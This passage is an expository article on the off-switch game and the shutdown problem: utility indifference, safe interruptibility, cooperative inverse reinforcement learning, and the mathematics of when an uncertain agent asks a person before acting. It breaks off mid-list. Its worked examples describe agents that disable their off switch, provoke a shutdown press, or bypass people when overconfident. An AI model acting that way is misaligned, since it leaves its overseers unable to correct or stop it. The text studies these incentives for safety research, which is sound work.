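# Agents that ask before acting: uncertainty about human values and the power to stop an AI

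## The shutdown problem and agents that learn what people want

An AI agent (any AI system that chooses between actions) may be unsure what the person it works for wants. It can propose an action, wait for a yes or no, and follow the answer, which researchers call asking or deferring. The agent learns about the person's preferences from the answer. Because a no can amount to "stop", an agent that benefits from this information can have a reason to let a person switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, formulated this idea mathematically in 2016. Their work was partly inspired by a problem posed a year earlier by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also in Berkeley, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had asked how to build a capable agent that lets its programmers turn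 it off and does nothing to prevent or cause the shutdown.

### Why an agent with a fixed goal avoids the off switch

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how good it is for the person. An agent rarely knows for certain what will follow from an action, so the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum.

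Suppose programmers give an agent a fixed utility function under which finishing a job is worth 10 and being off is worth 0. The agent expects, with probability 0.3, that someone will press its off switch before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it first disables the switch, it loses 1 in time and effort but finishes for certain, so it gets 9. It therefore disables the switch, and would do so as long as the time and effort took away less than 3. The agent needs no survival instinct to do this, because being switched off would stop it from finishing the job. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a line of Russell's, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

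Even if an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different utility function, it still ranks outcomes by the one it has, and a rewrite usually leads to worse outcomes by that ranking. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) therefore lists preserving oneself and one's goals among the things that are useful for very many goals. It allows exceptions where other parties react to the agent's goals. For example, an agent might benefit from changing itself so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

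### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a design problem. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers and does not manipulate or deceive them, and they took shutdown as the crudest case of correction. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a function $U_N$, a first attempt at describing what the agent should normally do, which may be wrong, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into one function $U$ under which the agent

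1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to;
4. builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise maximises $U_N$.

The obvious construction uses $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and gives a constant utility $c$ for shutting down when somebody does. For the earlier agent with the job worth 10, leaving the button alone is now worth 7 + 0.3*c*. Disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent disables it whenever *c* is below about 6.7. If the agent could also give up 1 unit of utility to make the programmers certain to press the button, doing so would be worth *c* − 1, which is the best option once *c* exceeds about 11.4. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. The second is worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button may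 do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it. Values of *c* between the two thresholds are safe only because interfering with the button lowers the agent's utility. As that loss approaches zero, the safe range shrinks to the single value 10, the utility available in normal operation, which changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference that recomputes the payoff for every first action $a_1$. In the version that the paper examines, the agent gets $U_N$ if there is no press and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if there is one, where

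$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, whatever the agent does, so the agent will not give up any utility merely to change the odds of a press. The agent also shuts down when told to.

The correction still has two faults. It fully compensates the agent for anything it loses by being switched off, including losses that matter only after the button is pressed. An agent writing control software for heavy machinery would therefore not spend even a second making the machines obey the stop signal, however badly $U_S$ rates a machine that keeps running, which violates the fourth requirement. The agent can also have an incentive to cause the button to be pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if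 it lands tails. Watching the toss has expected utility 5, so the agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, which has expected utility 10. The arm scores higher because the agent values an action by what happens when the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a cruder version of indifference just as fragile. In Carey's small games, the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would have expected from carrying on, calculated from the moment the button comes into play. The agent shuts down on command if avoiding that moment would slightly reduce its reward. But if avoiding it would slightly increase the reward, say because the button's hardware has some other use, the agent does so and nobody can stop it.

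Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as indifference at best, which seems fair. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to break or repair it.

Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, but were unconvinced by the idea. They imagine an agent with the goal of maximising the internal satisfaction of all humans, which must find out what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in their description of the goal, but the agent is uncertain only about the goal's details.

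### Interruptions that distort learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied a similar-sounding but different question in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives at each step. They assumed that the reward function was correct and asked whether a person's interventions during training would bias what the agent learns.

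In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody wanted it to.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's own behaviour, so that it does not count as an event in the world for the agent to learn about. An agent is safely interruptible if, in spite of the overrides, the behaviour it learns approaches what would be best if no interruption ever came again. (The overrides must be random, with a probability that rises towards 1 over time, or the agent might never explore enough to learn the task.) Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning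 keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The maximum runs over everything the agent could do next, so it makes no difference what the person actually forced it to do. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that really followed, forced ones included, and can learn to steer clear of places where people interrupt it. Substituting an action drawn from the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing, repairs the fault.

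Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, and offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The counterexample is valid but limited. Because the agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, it doesn't resist interruption, but it also learns nothing from being interrupted. If a person stops it because its goal is wrong, it returns to the same goal afterwards.

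### Uncertainty about the reward, and free information

For a stop to count as evidence, the agent needs beliefs that the evidence can change. Its prior is its probability distribution before an observation, and its posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

$$P(\theta \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(e)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever the agent does not know about the person's utility function, and $e$ is the observation. The agent's value uncertainty is its distribution over possible utility functions.

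*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The agent doesn't know θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Since the average θ is ½, 90 of either item has an expected utility of 45 and the mixed batch has 50, so the agent makes the mixed batch.

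An agent that is uncertain about its reward function, and can't learn more about it, needs only the average of the possible functions to decide what to do. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for sequences of decisions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The expected total reward of any policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states, $w \cdot R$, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. Since $\mathbb{E}[w \cdot R] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[R]$, the policy that is best for the average reward function is also best under the uncertainty. Uncertainty about values therefore doesn't make an agent safer on its own. If the agent can learn nothing more about its reward, it behaves exactly like one with a fixed reward function and has the same reasons to disable an off switch.

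Suppose the person acts first. She makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. If the agent sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and ⅓ with mean ⅙, so it expects 90 staples to be worth 75. If it sees two paperclips, 90 paperclips are likewise worth 75. If it sees one of each, its best choice is the mixed batch, worth 50. The three cases are equally likely, so before the person moves the agent can expect about 66.7 from its own batch, compared with 50 if it had to choose without seeing her move. No single average function reproduces this behaviour, because the agent's best choice now depends on what the person does. The agent gains only because her choice depends on θ. If she picked at random, the posterior would equal the prior and the agent could still expect only 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction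 for off switches, where the agent learns something from a person pressing the switch that it would not learn from a lightning strike.

The rise from 50 to 66.7 is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Let $A$ be a finite set of actions, $U(a)$ the utility of action $a$, and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the possible observations, exactly one of which will occur. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem and its assumptions. In these symbols it reads

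$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i)\,\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e_i] \;\geq\; \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. An agent that chooses now must take the same action whatever it would have observed, while an agent that looks first can pick a different action for each observation or the same one for all of them. So free information never lowers expected utility, and it raises it unless one action is best whatever the agent observes. Others made this argument before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954.

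"Free" means that making the observation changes neither the available actions nor their utilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. When these assumptions fail, an agent can have reason to refuse information. When they hold and the observation is a rational person's yes or no, the inequality gives an uncertain agent a reason to ask, which is the central result of the off-switch game.

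### Assistance games

An agent could learn about θ by watching a person. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring the person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it to give agents the right goals. The first is that an agent that watches a person make coffee every morning will conclude that coffee is rewarding and want it for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the agent the goal of getting the person what the person wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. The agent only observes expert behaviour, and a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches it poorly. The method leaves no room for the person to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, or for the agent to ask what the steam button does.

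Their alternative is the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, which later writers call an assistance game. It has two players, a person H and an agent R, and consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible parameters and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
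- a prior over the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of θ from the prior. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the agent know the prior. At each step, both see the state and act, then see each other's action and receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the person a motive to teach and the agent a motive to learn, although the rules specify neither.

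The paperclip and staple example shows how far this departs from passive observation. Working alone, the person would make one paperclip and one staple only if θ were exactly ½. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert demonstration is two staples. But an agent that expects expert demonstrations will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she gives up the 0.02 and makes one of each, the agent makes the mixed batch, worth 50. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An agent that assumed she was acting as an expert working alone would misread this as showing that θ is exactly ½. Teaching also helped in simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, where the agent estimated the reward better and performed better afterwards when demonstrations were chosen to teach than when they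 were expert demonstrations.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard in general, but it is easier here because only the person has private information, the value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem reduces to one for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, and that an optimal agent needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the person still chose actions to teach the agent, and the agent interpreted them as teaching.

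The optimal pair of policies assumes that the person and the agent agree on them before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in practice, since nobody can program the person. The advantage over a fixed goal also lasts only as long as the agent can still learn. If the person makes two staples and then leaves the agent to work alone, the averaging result applies again, and the agent behaves as though θ were known to be ⅙.

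## The off-switch game of 2016

The off-switch game is a one-round assistance game in which the person can only accept or reject a single proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues circulated it in 2016 and published it in 2017. They start from a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing said people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". People have since disputed whether a machine would try to avoid being switched off if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Both sides relied mostly on informal arguments, but the game is simple enough to calculate what a rational agent would do.

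### Three moves and their payoffs

The agent has one action in mind. Let $U$ be the utility of that action for the person, measured from what she would get if the agent switched itself off. A negative $U$ therefore means that the action is worse for her than having the agent do nothing. The person knows $U$, and the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and can

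- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it (disabling the off switch is one way to do this);
- ask, by telling the person what it would like to do and waiting for her answer;
- switch itself off.

If the agent asks and she says yes, it carries out the action. If she says no, it is off. Person and agent share the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Person says no | Person says yes |
|---|---|---|
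| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Ask | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's answer only matters if the agent asks. To answer, she just needs to recognise whether the proposed action is better than doing nothing. She doesn't need to write down her utility function, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she can't do correctly.

The agent may be unsure about $U$ even if it knows her values perfectly, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. For example, it might know exactly how much she likes quiet hotels but not know that builders are working next door to this one.

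Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a simple model of many different real situations. The game leaves out deception, physical coercion, and any second person or machine. It sets no penalty for bypassing the person, so if asking comes out best, this is not because the switch was hard to disable. But it sets no penalty for asking either, which favours asking, since real questions take up people's time.

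### The incentive to ask

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person says yes to an action worth $U$. A no is worth 0, so the expected utility of asking is $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. Without asking, the agent can get $\mathbb{E}[U]$ by acting or 0 by switching off, and it would choose whichever is larger. The incentive to ask, Δ, is the difference (writing π for $\pi(U)$):

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

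Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two possible differences, so

$$\Delta = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi U] - \mathbb{E}[U],\; \mathbb{E}[\pi U]\big) = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[-U(1-\pi)],\; \mathbb{E}[\pi U]\big).$$

The quantity $\mathbb{E}[-U(1-\pi)]$ is what the agent gains by asking instead of acting at once. It is the harm that the person's refusals prevent, minus any good they prevent. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[\pi U]$ is what the agent gains by asking instead of switching off. Δ is the smaller of the two gains because asking has to be better than both alternatives.

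The formula is easier to read in terms of what the agent would believe after hearing the answer. By the definition of conditional expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}[-U(1-\pi)] = -P(\text{no})\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\pi U] = P(\text{yes})\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{yes}].$$

If both answers are possible, Δ is positive exactly when $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no}]$ is negative and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{yes}]$ is positive. So asking is best when a no would make the action look bad to the agent and a yes would make it look good. If the action would still look good after a no, the agent does better to act without asking. If it would still look bad after a yes, the agent does better to switch itself off.

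### A person who always answers correctly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first take the person to be rational, meaning that she says yes if $U$ is at least 0 and no if it is negative. Their Theorem 1 states that with such a person

1. Δ is never negative, so asking is always among the agent's best moves;
2. Δ is positive, and asking is the only best move, if the agent gives some probability to $U > 0$ and some to $U < 0$.

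The proof takes a few lines. When $U$ is negative, π is 0, and so $-U(1-\pi)$ equals $-U$, which is positive. When $U$ is zero or more, π is 1 and $-U(1-\pi)$ is 0. In the same way, $\pi U$ equals $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$\Delta = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]\big).$$

Both are averages of nonnegative numbers, so neither can be negative, which proves part 1. For part 2, suppose the agent gives positive probability to $U < 0$. Then, for some $u > 0$, the action does at least $u$ of harm with some probability $\varepsilon > 0$, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)]$ is at least $u\varepsilon$. The same argument with good in place of harm shows that $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$ is positive, so Δ is positive.

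No arrangement between the agent and the person could do better than this, even if the agent could read her mind. Whatever they do, the person ends up with either $U$ or 0, and asking a rational person always gets her the larger one.

Theorem 1 closely resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it that way. But Good's decision-maker looks at the evidence and then chooses freely, while an agent that asks is bound by the answer. Neth notes that this difference doesn't matter in the original game. An agent free to ignore a rational person's no would obey it anyway, since she says no only when $U$ is negative.

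Neth also works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). An agent is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's utility for her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the agent asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8. The other form of the formula gives the same result, because Alice refuses with probability 0.4 and avoids an average loss of 20 when she does, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

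If the range ran from −60 to 40, the agent would expect the booking to be worth −10, and without the option of asking it would switch itself off. Asking has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the agent should propose the hotel even though it expects the answer to be no. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can add that the agent has no incentive to switch itself off.

This agent would give up some utility to have a broken off switch repaired, whereas the indifferent agents of the shutdown problem would give up nothing. In the original hotel example, the agent can get 18 with a working switch. If the switch is broken, the agent cannot ask and the best it can do is 10, so it would give up as much as 8 units of utility for the repair.

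### Small incentives and missing ones

The theorem holds however confident the agent is, but the size of Δ does depend on its confidence. Neth's second example has utilities from −10 to 90, so that the agent is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the range runs from −1 to 99, Δ falls to 0.005. In general, for a uniform belief from −*l* to *h* with *l* no larger than *h*,

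$$\Delta = \frac{l^2}{2(l + h)},$$

so with the width of the range held fixed, making the worst case ten times milder makes the incentive a hundred times weaker. An agent with a Δ of 0.005 would still ask in the game. It would stop asking if the question cost it even a hundredth of a unit in delay.

An agent can be highly confident and still have a large incentive to ask. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is worth 10 to the person but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −500. Acting has an expected utility of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 and asking has 9.9, so Δ is 5, which is more than the agent expects from the action itself. The incentive depends on the chance of harm multiplied by its average size, so even a small chance of severe harm can make it large.

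On the other hand, an agent can be very uncertain and have no reason to ask. If it thinks the hotel could be worth anything from 0 to 200, acting and asking are both worth 100, because Alice would say yes whatever the value. The incentive to ask comes from uncertainty about whether $U$ is above or below zero, not about how far above zero it is.

Russell has described the result to general readers in two slightly different ways. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the agent's uncertainty about human values directly gives it a positive incentive to preserve the off switch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the incentive "non-negative". Only the weaker wording is accurate for uncertainty in general, because the agent that is unsure of the hotel's exact value but sure it is at least 0 has an incentive of exactly zero. Russell also writes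 in the second essay that an uncertain agent will in general defer to human control. This goes beyond Theorem 1, which assumes a person who never approves a harmful action or refuses a good one. People do make such mistakes, and an agent that expects them may do better not to ask.

### How the incentive grows with uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a rational person one can work out Δ exactly. Write $U = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, so that Φ(*z*) is the probability that $Z$ is below *z*. Take μ ≥ 0 first, so that the agent would act if it couldn't ask. Then Δ is the expected harm that a no prevents:

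$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)] = -\int_{-\infty}^{-\mu/\sigma} (\mu + \sigma z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

The part of the integral with μ gives $-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$. For the rest, the integral of $z\varphi(z)$ from −∞ up to any point *c* is $-\varphi(c)$, which gives $+\sigma\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$. If μ is negative, the agent would otherwise switch itself off, and the same calculation for $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ gives the same result with |μ| in place of μ. Both cases fit into one formula:

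$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma).$$

If an action has an expected utility of 1 and σ is 1, then φ(1) is about 0.242 and Φ(−1) about 0.159, so Δ is about 0.083. If σ is 2, Δ is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.40, so doubling the standard deviation makes the incentive nearly five times as strong. If σ stays at 1 and the expected utility rises to 3, Δ drops to about 0.0004, because the agent now sees only about a 1 in 740 chance that the action is harmful.

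Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' plots show the same two tendencies, and differentiating the formula confirms that they hold everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \sigma} = \varphi(\mu/\sigma) > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial |\mu|} = -\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma) < 0.$$

The incentive always grows with the agent's uncertainty, σ, and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. For a given σ, it peaks at about 0.4σ when the mean is zero and the agent has no idea whether acting or switching off is better.

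Part of this carries over to beliefs of any shape. With a rational person, the expected value of asking is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Spreading the belief out around the same mean never lowers this average, because the person allows the action when it would help and refuses it when it would do harm. It can leave the average unchanged, for example when the whole belief stays above zero.

### Why a random press gives no reason to ask

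Suppose now that the person's answer has nothing to do with $U$. She says yes with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the action is worth to her. Asking then has an expected utility of

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi U] = p\,\mathbb{E}[U],$$

which lies somewhere between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and so can't exceed the larger of the two. Δ is zero or negative, however uncertain the agent is.

In the hotel example with utilities from −40 to 60, a rational Alice says yes 60% of the time. If she said yes just as often but decided by rolling a die, asking would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 instead of 18. Booking at once is worth 10, so the agent would book without asking. Asking is worth less with the die because it blocks good and bad bookings alike, whereas a rational Alice refuses only those that would harm her.

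Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who answers at random to lightning. An agent that expects its action to do good has every reason to stop such a human from switching it off, just as people install lightning rods. If the agent expects the action to be harmful on average, it switches itself off, because asking would only add the risk of an accidental yes.

There are exceptions where the agent loses nothing by asking a random person, namely if $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is 0 or if the agent is sure that the answer will match what it would have done anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken these ties to the indifference Soares and colleagues had reached in the shutdown problem.

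If designers model the person as a part of the agent's environment that presses the switch with some fixed probability, the agent's uncertainty about $U$ does not affect its decision.

### An agent that is already certain

An agent may also have nothing left to learn because it is sure of $U$, rightly or wrongly. Let *u* be the value it is sure of, and π the probability that the person says yes to an action with that value. The averages disappear from the formula for Δ, which becomes the smaller of $-u(1-\pi)$ and $u\pi$. If *u* is positive, $-u(1-\pi)$ is the smaller, as it is the only one that can be negative. If *u* is negative, $u\pi$ is the smaller for the same reason. Hence

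$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -u(1-\pi) & \text{if } u \geq 0, \\ u\pi & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

The preprint of *The Off-Switch Game* reverses these two cases in equation 4. As printed, Δ would never be negative, and an agent that is certain would lose nothing by asking even someone who answered at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still draw the correct conclusion. An agent that is certain loses by asking unless the person is sure to give the right answer, and even then it gains nothing, so it is at best indifferent.

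In the earlier shutdown example, the agent's job is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.3, so Δ is −10 × 0.3 = −3. The size of Δ matches the most the agent would give up to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard such behaviour as a fault in the agent's reasoning. They write that if the agent knows precisely what the person wants and thinks she may choose badly, it should take steps to prevent this. That seems right if the agent's certainty is justified. But Δ depends only on what the agent believes, so an agent that is certain but mistaken calculates the same Δ as one that is correct, and would bypass the person when she most needs the switch.

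All this concerns an agent whose only goal is the person's utility. A designer could also get an agent that is certain of that utility to accept shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down, as in the 2015 work on the shutdown problem, but that brings back the difficulty of choosing the reward.

### The cost of too much uncertainty

Since uncertainty strengthens the incentive to ask, a designer might want to make the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of this. They imagine a designer building an agent for customers the designer has never met. Market research shows how $U$ varies among customers, and each customer gives the agent a rough indication of her own $U$, with some random error. The agent combines the market research with the customer's indication using Bayes' rule. The designer can keep the agent more uncertain than it ought to be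 by programming it to believe that customers' indications are less reliable than they are.

For normal distributions, they calculated that the agent was worth most to the customer when the standard deviation of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. Increasing the standard deviation further raised Δ but lowered the agent's value. The loss for a given Δ was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

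An example with two hotels shows how the loss can arise. Suppose that, in the market research, hotel A has an average utility of 10 and hotel B an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 10 across customers. One customer indicates 0 for A and 20 for B, and the error in her indications also has a standard deviation of 10. Under Bayes' rule, the agent should weight the research and her indications equally, expect 5 from A and 10 from B, and propose B. If the designer programs the agent to believe that the error has a standard deviation of 30, the agent gives her indications a weight of only one tenth, expects 9 from A and 2 from B, and proposes A.

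Even if the customer answers rationally, the agent's proposal now gives her an expected utility of about 6.0, when B would have given her about 10.3. The designer has raised Δ, the agent's own estimate of its incentive to ask, from about 0.25 to about 0.87 by making the agent ask about the wrong hotel.

If the agent had only one possible action and the person were rational, extra uncertainty would have caused no loss, because she would still have picked the better of $U$ and 0. With several actions, she can reject a bad proposal, but the agent doesn't learn from this which of the others she would have preferred. This is probably why the loss grows with the number of actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for human oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

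"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Safety alone requires much less if the person is rational, because the agent will then ask as long as it gives some probability to the action being harmful and some to it being good, even if those probabilities are badly wrong. It needs accurate probabilities to propose actions worth approving.

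### One source of information

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about $U$ only from the person's response at the switch. If it had another source of information, it might have less to gain by asking. If the agent in the first hotel example became certain from Alice's old travel reviews that she would like the hotel, Δ would fall from 8 to 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said a key component of their approach was that the person is the source of information about utility. They left for later work whether an agent would have an incentive to manipulate that source. They expected the close link with the value of information to keep the agent from misleading the person about her own preferences, but they did not prove it.

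## When the person may give the wrong answer

Theorem 1 assumes a person who always answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this assumption doesn't hold in many situations, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows it is supposed to drive there safely. If something is wrong with its driving, a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond to it, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because their concern is the toddler's limited reasoning.

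### Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, and her mistakes are rarer the more they cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic rule, under which she says yes to an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is, in the same units as utility. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, her answer becomes a coin toss. If β is 10, she accepts a hotel worth 10 to her with probability 0.73 and one worth 50 with probability 0.993, but she refuses a hotel worth −1 only slightly more than half the time.

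In this model, the person is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. A wrong answer about an action worth $U$ loses $|U|$ in utility and has probability $1/(1 + e^{|U|/\beta})$, so the expected loss never exceeds about 0.28β. Whatever the agent believes about $U$, its incentive to ask, Δ, is therefore at most about 0.28β lower than it would be with a rational person. In the first hotel example, with utilities from −40 to 60, Δ was 8 for a rational Alice, so the agent should still ask if her β is as high as 28.

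Theorem 2 gives the exact incentive when the agent's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so for a belief of any shape

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi U] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi, U).$$

To get Δ, subtract the value of the agent's best alternative to asking. If μ is zero or more, the alternative is to act, and $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] - \mu$ equals $-\mu P(\text{no})$. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi]$ equals $-|\mu| P(\text{yes})$. Either way, $|\mu|$ is multiplied by the probability that the person overrules what the agent would have done on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a correction. Hence

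$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}(\pi, U) - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

For a normal belief, the covariance has a simpler form. The normal density $f$ satisfies $(u - \mu) f(u) = -\sigma^2 f'(u)$, and integration by parts gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, U) = \int \pi(u)(u-\mu)f(u)\,du = -\sigma^2\!\int \pi(u) f'(u)\,du = \sigma^2\!\int \pi'(u) f(u)\,du.$$

The last integral is the average of π′, the slope of the person's choice rule, which gives Theorem 2:

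$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

(The proof sketch in the preprint assigns the cases μ ≥ 0 and μ < 0 the wrong way round, but the formula is correct.)

The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the corrections came at random. The first term is what it expects to gain because they depend on how good the action is. $\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ measures how much more likely the person is to say yes as the action gets better. If it is negative, she tends to refuse the better actions, and the agent never gains by asking her. For a noisily rational person, π′ equals π(1 − π)/β. This is small if β is large, because her answers then depend little on $U$. It is also small if π is close to 0 or 1, because the agent can then predict her answer without asking.

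Suppose the agent expects an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1. With a rational person, Δ was about 0.083. With a β of 1, the first term is 0.178 and the second is 0.303, so Δ is −0.125 and the agent acts without asking. If the standard deviation is 2, the terms are 0.562 and 0.352, and Δ is 0.210. More uncertainty can therefore make asking worthwhile even when the person is less reliable. When μ is 0, the second term is zero and the agent should ask however large β is, because it has no preferred choice for the person to overrule.

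### Other beliefs and other patterns of mistakes

Neither normal beliefs nor logistic mistakes are natural assumptions in many situations. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to do without both. They describe the agent's situation by five numbers:

- $p_+$, the probability that $U$ is at least 0 (and so $p_- = 1 - p_+$ that it is negative);
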